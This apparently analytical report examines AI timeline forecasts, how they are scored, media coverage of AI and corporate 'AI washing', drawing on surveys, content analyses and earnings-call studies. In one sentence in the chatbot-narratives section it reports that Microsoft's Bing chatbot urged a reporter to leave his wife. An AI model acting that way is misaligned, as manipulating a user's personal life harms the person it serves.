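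Differences within the survey suggest that the forecasts depended on more than technical evidence. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the others, although they could all read the same papers. Wording mattered even more. Researchers asked to name a year for a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for given years put it 34 years away. Forecasts for AI doing "every task" and "every occupation" were almost 70 years apart. These effects make any single date unreliable, but they can't explain the change since 2022, because the wording stayed the same.

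Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers from more conferences than in 2022, and only 15% of those they contacted took part. They found that answers from people at the two original conferences were very similar to the rest. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that combining the answers also takes judgement, since someone has to fit a curve to each person's three estimates and choose how to average the curves.

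Survey results also become part of the publicity about AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. Some respondents to later surveys had therefore probably seen their colleagues' forecasts.

AI models improved at the same time as news coverage of them grew, so the surveys can't separate the effects of the two on forecasts. At least one of the new forecast dates already looks much too late.

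In 2023, researchers thought AI was still 27 years from solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The writer Benjamin Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI seems to have solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

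### Todd's scoring of the last 18 months

In his October 2026 article, Todd compared forecasts from several groups with what had happened since early 2025. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

Much of his evidence comes from LEAP, which he joined in August 2025. He forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. He also used time horizons from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

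Another group's forecasts were more accurate on FrontierMath. The research organisation Epoch AI analysed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of them fairly new to AI and half of them expecting human-level AI by 2030. Their forecasts were close on most benchmarks, but their median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was about half the real figure.

| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
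|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 421 people in Epoch AI's analysis | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Median LEAP expert, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | 421 people in Epoch AI's analysis | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
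| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The revenue figures are annualised. The 421 forecasters had some help with FrontierMath, because a new OpenAI model raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time they were answering. Some guessed too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, because they wrongly expected developers to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. The median forecast was 62%, and developers reported 82%.

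Todd also scored *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. It projected that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic actually had about $65 billion. Other parts of the scenario have run late. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work and found that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the pace they had described, so a year of predicted progress was taking about 18 months. They later raised that estimate to about 75%.

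They could have headlined a more flattering number. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, and taking the median would have given 84%. Actual coding time horizons were slightly ahead of their model's prediction but well behind the graph they had published, which contained an error.

### How far to trust the scoring

Todd scored his own forecasts, and he says the figures in his first article weren't formal predictions. The LEAP forecasts are better evidence because the panel recorded them before anyone knew the results. Todd's finding about company leaders depends more on which of their statements he counts, because they speak often and seldom give probabilities.

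It also depends on how much lateness he forgives. By his rule of thumb, what leaders expected in six months took six to 18. An event that takes 18 months instead of six is only a year late, but it takes three times as long as promised. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, AI that a leader promised in five years could take 15, which would be a large error for an investor or government planning for it.

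Stricter grading gives a much worse result. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) collects the "loudest" public predictions and counts each as a hit or a miss. As of September 2026, only one of its five settled predictions had come true, the Olympiad gold medal. The misses included Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Musk has since moved that date to the end of 2026 or 2027. Five predictions are too few to establish a rate, and choosing loud ones favours extreme claims. The site and Todd may still agree about the facts, because the site counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, where Todd would call it a near miss.

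Todd has a stake as well. He writes a newsletter about AGI and co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI. Critics had said his 2025 article repeated company hype, so he had a reason to show that it had been too cautious. He does report his worst miss, which was giving AI a 7% chance of solving a major open maths problem by the end of 2027.

The same test should apply to sceptics' forecasts. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. The collection *2025 in AI predictions* records the AI researcher François Chollet suggesting that the AI bubble would burst in 2026. With a few weeks of the year left, the large companies are still increasing their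 spending. Both optimists and sceptics can be overconfident. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On one question about programming contests, their ranges were so narrow and so different that at most half could be right.

### Jobs, growth and cures

Forecasts of AI capabilities, revenue and use have mostly been too low. But Todd and most of the forecasters he examined correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

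Company leaders had suggested larger effects. In May 2025, Amodei said AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% in one to five years. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The one-year mark has passed, but his forecast remains open until May 2030. When someone wrote in August 2025 that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, Musk replied that the estimate was "about right". LEAP's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030.

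Medical forecasts will take longer to settle. Hassabis said in 2025 that AI might help to end all disease within about a decade. Amodei's 2024 essay suggested that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Many scientists are unconvinced, as the headline of The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* indicates. Drugs need years of trials, so a shortage of cures in 2026 is only weak evidence that these forecasts will fail by 2035.

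Leaders may overstate these effects because dramatic forecasts appeal to investors. They may also know much more about models than about hospitals and labour markets, where employers have to reorganise work and regulators have to approve products. That gap in knowledge would explain why they have been more accurate about benchmarks than about jobs. A financial motive alone wouldn't, since it gives them a reason to exaggerate both.

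### Amodei and Hassabis at Davos

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that AI would take over software developers' work within about a year and do Nobel-level research in several fields within two. At the same meeting, Hassabis put human-level AI five to ten years away. Both run leading AI developers and gain if people believe that AI will soon be very powerful, so that shared interest can't explain why their forecasts differ.

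Their interests differ in that Anthropic needed outside investors to pay for its growth, while Google can support DeepMind from the profits of an established business. This could explain why their forecasts differ, but so could other things. Hassabis requires AGI to have every cognitive ability that people have, which is a higher standard than outstanding research in several fields. They may also disagree about how much current methods can achieve.

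In January 2025 Amodei gave his date as 2026 or 2027. A year later, after Anthropic had raised a great deal of money, he was still saying about two years at most. If the date were mainly a way to raise money, one might expect it to change with Anthropic's need for funds. It looks more like a settled belief than a pitch, though he could have come to hold that belief partly because it suited him.

A shared interest might still explain why both men expect AGI well before LEAP's forecast of 2050. But LEAP's experts have underestimated progress on several short-range questions, so some of the gap probably reflects their caution. No one can yet calculate how much of it comes from the experts' errors and how much from the leaders' incentives.

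Amodei's one-year forecast for software ends in January 2027. It will probably prove too early, because Todd expects an 80% time horizon of only about six hours by the end of 2026, and developers work on projects that last for months. Amodei's forecast for research looks better in mathematics, where AI has already done work that most experts expected to come decades later.

### Forecasters have interests too

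Forecasting organisations compete for clients, donors and attention. The Forecasting Research Institute ends its report on the 2022 tournament by inviting readers to fund its work. The institute has a reason to present expert forecasts as valuable, so its finding that individuals couldn't beat a simple trend line is more credible.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how well AI can forecast. In early 2026, the institute reported that superforecasters expected AI to beat their score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028, and called them the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that many of them thought such a win would mean little. The human scores came from 2024, many questions concerned sports or financial data, and with enough AI systems taking the test, one could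 win by luck. These objections to the test are fair, and they also defend the company's product.

AI improved faster than either side had suggested. De Neufville (2026) recounts in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by July 2026 the institute judged that AI had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. He had been a sceptic in 2025 and changed his mind, though by then he was working with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasting. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions.

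Start-ups such as Preseen have an incentive to claim that AI can compete with the best human forecasters. Human superforecasters would benefit from denying this, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July that even a few of the best were no longer confident they could beat AI.

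## What studies of news coverage and public narratives find

People learn what AI can do, or may soon do, mostly from news stories, and few read the results of forecasting tournaments. Journalists decide whom to quote and how much doubt to include. Media scholars have tallied whom journalists quote about AI and compared the tone of their stories.

### How content analysis works

Researchers usually begin by searching a news database for articles on a subject from chosen outlets and dates. The choice of outlets affects the results because a business newspaper will print more stories about product launches than a general one. The researchers then write questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether an article mentions a benefit of AI, and people called coders answer them for every article.

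Coders may disagree about whether a phrase like "game-changing" counts as hype, so researchers give several of them the same articles and compare their answers. The percentage of articles on which they agree can be misleading when a feature is rare. For example, if two coders each find hype in 5 of 100 articles, but only two articles are on both lists, they agree on 94 articles, including 92 in which neither found hype.

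A measure called Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The students disagree about 6% of the articles, and chance alone would produce disagreement about roughly 9.5%, so their alpha is only 0.37. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and researchers usually want at least 0.80.

A high alpha means the coders applied the rules in the same way. It doesn't measure whether the claims they coded are accurate, because a coder's decision to mark "AI will transform medicine" as hype language doesn't depend on whether the prediction comes true.

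### Three American newspapers before ChatGPT

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, published between July 2021 and June 2022. Each article had AI as a main subject and discussed it in the headline or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded 40 features, and agreement between them (alpha) was generally above 0.80.

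Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. The balance depended heavily on whom the journalist quoted. The researchers called a source "invested" if that person was involved in developing or selling the AI product under discussion, so the term could cover university scientists as well as executives.

| Articles | Number | Benefits dominate | Costs dominate |
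|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting only invested people | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Quoting invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Quoting no invested people | 41 | 12% | 71% |
| Quoting a politician or official | 35 | 14% | 63% |
| Quoting a former company employee | 32 | 31% | 56% |
| In the Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| In the New York Times | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| In the Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 50% |

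The 12% is only five of the 41 articles in that group, and some of the 41 quoted nobody. Those may have been opinion columns, whose writers are freer to criticise. Even so, the gap between 12% and 71% is too large to be due to chance.

Journalists sometimes supplied the criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only people with a vested interest, 38% in the New York Times still focused mainly on drawbacks, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

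Hype language was rare and usually confined to a sentence or two connected with someone from industry who was invested in the product. Disappointment was more common and was the main theme of some articles. A July 2021 New York Times article described IBM's Watson, which IBM had promoted with grand promises, as a "sobering example" of hype and hubris. The Wall Street Journal had the most favourable coverage overall, but it also ran whole articles criticising AI hype.

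The newspapers were more hopeful about AI's future than about its present. About 41% of the articles compared the present with the future, and most of those predicted that AI would improve, at least in some respects. Articles that quoted only people invested in AI were almost four times as likely to describe a brighter future as articles that quoted only people who weren't. These comparisons are the closest the study comes to timeline forecasts, since hardly any of the articles mentioned AGI.

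### Why the dates matter

The sample ends five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The number of AI articles in the three newspapers peaked in 2019, dipped, and then rose sharply in 2023. Vicsek and colleagues call a period hype only if it shows both hype language and growing attention, and they conclude that 2021–22 wasn't one. Mass unemployment, now a common topic in the debate, came up in only five of the 208 articles. The result can't be extended to later years, when company leaders were giving dates for AGI and journalists had to decide how to report them.

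On June 29, 2022, the Wall Street Journal reported that researchers thought it was time to "reset expectations" after years of companies talking up AI's potential. Other articles in the sample described progress as gradual evolution. The journalists were right that some companies had exaggerated, and right about Watson, but readers who concluded that AI would advance slowly were soon proved badly wrong. These newspapers were fairly independent of company promises, but that didn't help them predict the rapid progress that followed.

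Vicsek and colleagues also review studies of later coverage, many of which use only headlines or parts of articles because there is so much to read. Two of these studies, Roe and Perkins (2023) and Ryazanov and colleagues (2024), suggest that journalists gave more weight to risks after ChatGPT appeared. Karanouh (2023) found that positive coverage still predominated. Both findings could be true, since risks can become more prominent while most coverage remains favourable.

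### Industry's share of the coverage

Brennen and Nielsen's earlier study, *An Industry-Led Debate*, was more critical of journalists. It examined eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets and concluded that the coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims. According to Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and other industry initiatives, from running shoes to brain preservation. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles. Industry supplied a third of the sources, nearly twice as many as universities and six times as many as government. Journalists seldom asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem a company said it would solve.

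The British and American studies mostly measured different things, so their findings conflict less than they appear to. About three-quarters of the American articles also quoted a company employee. Industry can dominate the choice of subjects and speakers even when the articles are cautious. The British articles also appeared while AI coverage was growing, and the American ones during a lull.

*Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) found that news mentions of academic AI specialists, who could in principle provide a disinterested view, went mostly to those with ties to industry. The researchers counted how often 114 news outlets mentioned the 150 most cited specialists in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 16% with industry ties received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. The researchers found no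 significant relationship between how often other academics cited a specialist and how often the news mentioned that specialist.

Fame explains part of this result. Twelve of the 300 scholars received 64.1% of all mentions, while more than half received none. Nine of those twelve had strong industry ties. The figures therefore reflect a few celebrities' careers as much as industry's general appeal to reporters. Companies may also have hired these people because they were already well known. The count starts in 1980, so it may include many mentions from before a scholar joined a company.

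British technology journalists gave Brennen and colleagues more ordinary reasons. Finding a new source takes time, and the person may turn out to be dull, so reporters go back to people who answer quickly and speak well. Some had traffic targets. Some admitted reusing quotations from other outlets, so one interview can put the same expert into many stories. One journalist received at least one email a day mentioning AI. All of this favours organisations with large press offices, even if reporters are not biased towards industry.

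### How the New York Times covered chatbots

Bareis, the political scientist who commented on clickbait, has studied the period that Vicsek and colleagues missed. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, examined the websites of six chatbots, public statements by prominent technology figures, and 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. He looked for recurring metaphors and stories, and found four:

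1. **The chatbot that knows everything.** ChatGPT's opening page invited users to "Ask me anything", although the system produced text by predicting likely words and often got facts wrong.
2. **The uncanny machine.** In February 2023, the reporter Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife.
3. **The battle of the giants.** Headlines presented competition between technology companies as an arms race.
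4. **Salvation or apocalypse.** Technology leaders promised enormous benefits, and newspapers gave wide coverage to warnings of extinction.

His most surprising finding is that the New York Times used the language of battle more than the chief executives did. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told the newspaper that he was sometimes concerned when people used the word "race". Journalists can therefore dramatize a narrative that their sources are trying to play down. But Pichai had a reason to sound restrained, since governments were starting to consider regulation, and the rivalry was real. Geoffrey Hinton, then still at Google, told the newspaper that the company had to respond once Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine.

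The study can't show how common such coverage was. Bareis chose the 86 articles from several hundred search results because they dealt with what chatbots could do, and he reports no test of whether another reader would have sorted them as he did. His definition of hype as "exaggerated and implausible" promotion has the same weakness as Belsunces Gonçalves's, because applying it requires a view of what the technology can achieve.

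He also argues that people who promote hype aren't lying, because they don't care whether their claims are true. Such indifference would differ from both strategic exaggeration and motivated belief. It may describe some of the 17 prominent figures he lists, but they range from Musk and Altman to Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. Public statements reveal little about how much any of them cares about the truth, and all 17 are unlikely to have the same attitude to it.

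Bareis recommends denying such people a platform and directing any criticism at their authority to speak, since arguing about plausibility only draws more attention to them. This would make it hard to discover when a speaker with a stake in the claim is right, as one of his own examples shows. In May 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that AI would approach human reasoning "already next year", not around 2050 as people had thought. Campaigners and scientists accused her of hype. There is no agreed way to test her claim, but after the mathematical results of 2026, her date looks much closer to the truth than 2050.

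### Stories of inevitability and of a race between states

Governments also promote narratives about AI, and they have the budgets to act on them. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) compared 14 official documents, speeches and web pages in which China, the United States, France and Germany set out their plans for AI between 2017 and 2021. The four governments made much the same argument. They described AI as a historic break that will happen whatever anyone does. They warned that other countries were racing ahead and that falling behind would threaten the nation's prosperity and security. They also said that the outcome was uncertain and that the country therefore needed strong leadership.

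Emmanuel Macron said in March 2018 that the AI revolution was "happening today", not 50 or 60 years away. German officials warned that in this phase "the fast beat the slow". Chinese planners called AI a new focus of international competition, and the American defence department predicted that countries that failed to adopt it would have obsolete weapons and a lower standard of living.

The governments differed over what AI was for, and each tied it to goals it already had. German officials emphasised manufacturing and ethics, and Macron spoke of health, the environment and humanist values. The Trump administration wanted to remove barriers for American companies and workers. China's plan included using AI to monitor the public mood and maintain social stability.

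Bareis and Katzenbach see a contradiction in describing AI as unstoppable and then calling for leaders to steer it. The contradiction is milder than they suggest, because a government could reasonably think that powerful AI is coming regardless and that policy will determine who builds it and who benefits. Their stronger point is that describing AI as inevitable leaves out the people making the choices. Voters are less likely to ask whether to pay for AI if officials tell them it can't be stopped.

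The similarity between the four governments' accounts is also weaker evidence than it seems. A government that thought AI unimportant wouldn't have written a strategy for it, so the sample includes only governments that had already decided to act. Officials also write these papers partly to justify spending, and rivalry with other countries is one of the best justifications, as Japan's Fifth Generation project showed in the 1980s.

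The claim that states are racing to develop AI is a good example of a performative claim, one that helps make itself true. China's planners cited other countries' AI strategies as a reason to hurry, and their own plan then gave those countries a reason to hurry too. Once officials in several countries believe they are in a race and fund it, the description is accurate, but that doesn't show the race was unavoidable at the start. Showing how much the strategies contributed would require comparing these countries with similar ones that published none.

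Lighter journalism also presents AI as inevitable, even with no government or company behind it. In October 2025, the New York Times published an essay by A.J. Jacobs about trying to avoid AI for 48 hours. He gave up email because machine learning filters out the spam, and he found AI in the management of electricity, water and groceries. In *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, Karpf (2026) objects that AI seems inescapable only because Jacobs defines it so broadly, and that avoiding chatbots for two days would have been easy. Karpf calls himself a sceptic and has a book to sell, but in the same post he concedes that AI coding tools have made significant strides, which carries more weight coming from him. His objection is convincing, and the essay illustrates how a definition can create a narrative, but one essay can't show how often newspapers do this.

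### What 4,000 AI researchers think

If a few powerful speakers dominate the public debate, it may misrepresent the people who do most of the research. To investigate this, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed AI researchers and compared their opinions with public surveys and with the team's own view of the public debate. They did not ask respondents whether prominent voices spoke for them. They invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 replies (about 4%) from June and July 2024, and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

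Researchers were more optimistic than the public. Only 9% of them thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of people in a British survey. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of researchers saw more benefits than risks, while 33% saw them as roughly equal. The headline figure of 87% combines these two groups, so it makes researchers sound more enthusiastic than they were.

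Researchers gave scattered answers when asked to name the one thing that worried them most. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Hype was the main worry for 5.1%, and existential risk for 3.4%. The survey team presented the existential risk figure as a corrective to public debate. Karanam, who did most of the coding, adds in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it "doesn't tell the full story", since more people named the control or alignment of advanced AI. Someone may think a catastrophe quite possible and still worry more about fraud, so the figure doesn't contradict surveys that ask researchers for probabilities.

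About half of respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable, a quarter disagreed and a quarter took neither side. The question included no definition of AGI and no date. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a separate survey of 475 members of the main American AI society, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Many researchers may therefore believe that AGI is inevitable without accepting the short timelines that company leaders predict.

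Where researchers worked made less difference than one would expect from financial incentives alone. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, a view that suits their employers. But they were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% versus 4%). They may see more of it, or fear the disappointment that could follow.

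O'Donovan and colleagues also say their results support the idea, part of MacKenzie's certainty trough, that people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed. The survey doesn't really test this. It found that researchers disagree with each other, but they could disagree even if each of them felt sure. It also had no comparable answers from people one step removed, such as investors.

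UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) has a similar gap in its comparison with public debate, because the team didn't measure the debate. The team could measure it by applying its own list of worries to news articles from the summer of 2024 and comparing the proportions. The answers are also getting old. They were first reported in March 2025, and the researchers surveyed had answered a year before AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad.

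### Does the source change the story, and does the story change forecasts?

The link between invested sources and favourable articles could arise in several ways. An enthusiastic engineer may win a reporter over. A reporter who has already decided to write a favourable piece may call only the engineer. Or the event itself may influence both the choice of source and the tone, since reporters would naturally quote the company's head of product about a product launch and someone who was harmed about a biased hiring system.

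Differences between newspapers explain part of the link, but probably not all of it. If the newspaper alone determined the tone, the average for any group of articles would, apart from chance, fall between the Washington Post's 29% favourable and the Wall Street Journal's 58%. Articles quoting only invested people reached 71%, and those quoting none of them fell to 12%, so the sources or the subjects probably matter as well. An experiment could separate these two effects by giving many journalists the same facts about one product and randomly choosing which experts each could interview.

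Even if sources change the tone of coverage, readers may not change their expectations. Vicsek and colleagues note that audiences rarely adopt a newspaper's view wholesale, and that its influence depends on readers' education, values and experience of the subject. Content analysis can't detect this influence because it examines only articles. There is little evidence that coverage changes forecasts, and the best source of it may be a panel such as LEAP, which questions the same people repeatedly. If their forecast dates changed after a burst of publicity that contained no technical news, the publicity would be the likely cause.

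For now, surveys of AI researchers offer a rough comparison. Newspaper coverage of AI began to climb around 2016 and was still well above its early-2010s level in 2022. Over those six years, researchers' combined forecast for when human-level AI would arrive moved by only one year. The 13-year jump came in 2023, when both the coverage and the models had changed. More coverage evidently wasn't enough to bring the date forward in the earlier period, though the newspapers' disappointed tone in 2022 may have offset the effect of the extra coverage.

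## Company talk, company action and share prices

Studies of news coverage can show whom journalists quoted about AI, but not whether those people did what they promised. For listed companies, researchers can compare what executives say on quarterly earnings calls, where they present results to investors, with later hiring, patents and spending, which show part of what the company did. They can therefore measure AI washing as the gap between a company's talk about AI and its action, without having to prove that anyone made a false statement, as a court case would require.

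### How much of the talk describes AI in use

Fortune reported in March 2026 that, by Goldman Sachs's count, executives at 70% of S&P 500 companies had talked about AI on their latest earnings calls, the highest share so far. Only 10% quantified AI's effect on a specific use, and 1% quantified its effect on earnings.

Economists at the St. Louis Fed, a branch of the US central bank, searched 490,000 earnings call transcripts for sentences about productivity (*AI and Productivity*, 2026). About 95% of the sentences that mentioned AI were about future gains, which investors couldn't check yet. But executives talk about the future on these calls whatever the subject, and roughly three-quarters of the other productivity sentences were also forward-looking.

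Written filings show a similar pattern. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, used a language model to classify 26,279 passages about AI in the filings of S&P 500 companies, and corrected the results with a hand-checked sample of 1,000. Passages about AI were 6.3 times as frequent in 2023–2025 as in 2017–2022, while passages reporting that the company was using AI were 3.3 times as frequent. The share of AI passages that described AI in use fell from about 26% to about 13.5%.

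Karasan calls this dilution because reports of real use grew, but other talk about AI grew faster. If companies had been talking about AI instead of using it, reports of use would probably have become rarer. The extra passages were mostly general or unclear, but Karasan warns that they aren't necessarily meaningless. A company that lists AI among its business risks, for example, adds to the amount of AI talk without boasting.

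### Comparing talk with hiring

Boyuan Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, compared talk with action at 721 American companies between 2016 and 2024. Li left out technology companies in order to study firms that use AI in some other business, so the results say little about developers such as OpenAI. The method had four steps:

1. For each year, Li trained a program on call transcripts to find the 100 terms that executives used most similarly to "AI". "Generative AI" became prominent in 2023, for example.
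2. ChatGPT then answered questions about each passage containing these terms, such as whether the company was investing in AI and whether the work needed staff with AI skills. Li kept passages about AI that the company was developing itself and dropped those about buying it from others.
3. The talk score is the share of AI terms in the executives' prepared remarks, with more weight on terms closer in meaning to "AI".
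4. The action score is the share of a company's jobs that involve AI, according to descriptions in employees' online résumés.

Li checked the scores against patents. Companies with more AI staff went on to file more AI patents, and more valuable ones, but companies that talked more did not.

Companies that talked more about AI later employed more AI specialists. But large, well-funded companies do more of both, so Li also compared each company with itself over time. In this comparison, when a company talked about AI more than usual, its AI staffing over the next two years was no higher than usual. Before 2019, however, more talk had predicted more hiring.

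This result has an innocent explanation in the 2025 paper, which counted only talk about current AI work. If a company hires ten engineers and then tells investors about them, its talk wouldn't predict further hiring. Li's poster for a January 2026 conference uses a fairer test, counting talk about future plans instead, and still shows no link.

The poster also counts 246 incidents between early 2016 and mid-2022 in which a company talked about its AI plans and then hired no AI staff for two years. If each incident is one quarter, they make up less than 2% of the roughly 15,000 company-quarters in the sample from that period. The standard is strict, since a company that made grand promises and hired one AI engineer wouldn't count. The incidents were concentrated in manufacturing and were more likely at smaller companies.

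Hiring is an imperfect measure of action. A company can retrain its existing staff, and some employees never describe their work online. Since ChatGPT appeared, companies have also been able to do a lot with AI by paying for access to another company's model. Li's filter removes passages that mention outsourcing, but it can't detect when executives describe a system they bought as their own project.

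### Comparing talk with spending

The evidence on investment is different, and it has changed quickly. *AI Hype or Reality?* (Bass, Dueholm and colleagues, 2024) found that executives talked about AI much more after ChatGPT, without a similar rise in spending on equipment, buildings and research. The same economists had counted a more than fivefold increase in sentences mentioning AI, and asked whether companies were acting on what they said.

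In *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, a study published by the San Francisco Fed, Kalyani and Huiyu Li (2026) scored companies by how often and how favourably they discussed AI on earnings calls. Almost a quarter of listed American companies counted as positive about AI by the third quarter of 2025. In the first three quarters of that year, those companies' capital investment grew about 25 percentage points faster than that of other companies, whose investment shrank slightly.

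AI-positive companies added 11 percentage points to the growth of capital investment in 2025, and 10 of those points came from the largest of them, mostly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Many of the other AI-positive companies invested little more than before. That doesn't necessarily mean they were AI washing, because a smaller company that rents computing from Amazon is also paying for AI, but its payments count as running costs rather than capital investment. Kalyani and Li point out that demand from such companies is one reason the largest companies are investing.

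All four giants also develop AI models, so they resemble the frontier developers more closely than Boyuan Li's manufacturers do. Their spending is good evidence that they believe much of what they tell investors, since a company that privately expected little from AI would have no reason to risk so much on it. But the spending doesn't show that they are right, and a chief executive with a motivated belief would spend just as much.

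### Does competition make companies boast or keep quiet?

A company might also understate what it is doing with AI, which some researchers call AI hushing, to keep competitors from copying it. Rivalry increases the incentives for both boasting and secrecy, so economic theory doesn't clearly predict whether it makes companies say more or less about their AI.

Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, ranked each company against similar ones from 1 to 10, once for how much it said about its past AI investment and once for the share of its staff with AI skills. A company ranked 8 for talk and 5 for action scores +3, which counts as washing, while a negative score counts as hushing. Ju measured rivalry by comparing competitors' research spending with the company's own.

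Companies under more pressure from rivals tended to engage in more AI washing. They invested more in AI, but their talk about it grew by more than their investment. The effect was modest, at about 0.8 of a rank for a one-standard-deviation increase in pressure. To check that rivalry was the cause, Ju used American states' research tax credits. A credit in another state leads competitors there to spend more on research without directly changing the company's own spending, and washing rose in that case too.

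Ju's ranks can't show how common washing is overall. If every company doubled its talk about AI, the ranks and scores would stay the same. If some companies rank higher for talk than for action, others must rank lower, so some "hushing" appears even if nobody is hiding anything.

Ju found that rivalry leads to washing on average, and hushing remains mostly a theoretical possibility. A later version of *Caught up in the AI rat race* adds that the effect of rivalry disappears among companies with a lot to lose by revealing secrets. This may be relevant to frontier developers, whose training methods are valuable to competitors, though Ju didn't study them separately.

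### Event studies and the reward for talk

Companies have a financial motive to talk about AI only if investors respond by paying more for their shares. Economists test this with event studies, which measure how share prices move around a particular kind of news. Suppose Ledgerwell, the invented accounting company, has listed its shares, and they rise by 3% in the three days around an earnings call while the whole market rises by 1%. The difference of 2 percentage points is called the abnormal return. It might be a response to talk about AI, to good profits or to a takeover rumour. Researchers therefore average over thousands of calls, so that unrelated news tends to cancel out, and adjust for other things investors learn at the same time, especially whether profits beat expectations.

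In the 2026 poster, Boyuan Li reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI talk is associated with a return about 0.2% higher over three days, or $20 million for a company worth $10 billion. (The 2025 paper says 0.25 of a basis point, or 0.0025%, which is almost certainly an error for 0.25 of a percentage point.) The gain later reverses, becoming a 1.9% loss within a year. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI staffing has no immediate effect on the share price but is associated with a 9.3% gain over twelve months.

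Whether AI talk is followed by a long-run loss depends on the version of Li's paper. In the 2025 version, talk was still associated with somewhat higher returns a year later, and only companies that talked about AI and then employed no AI staff did worse. The results may differ because Li changed the kind of talk counted. *Speculation in the Age of AI*, a conference paper, also reports that investors at first overvalue companies whose AI talk exceeds their efforts.

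*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026) found a larger effect among about 2,300 listed companies in China outside finance and software. Its talk score includes a new check for exaggeration, in which an AI model compares the charts in company presentations with the surrounding text. The score rises when a generic picture appears beside a bold claim.

| For one standard deviation more | Li, 2025 paper | Li, 2026 poster | Wen and Guo, China |
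|---|---|---|---|
| Talk, days around the call | About +0.25% | +0.2% | +1.3% |
| Talk, longer run | Weaker gain for up to a year | −1.9% within a year | No clear effect after 180 days |
| Talk without action, longer run | Worse after 270 and 360 days | No separate figure | About −7% after 180 days |
| Action, longer run | Gain | +9.3% after 12 months | About +5% after 180 days |

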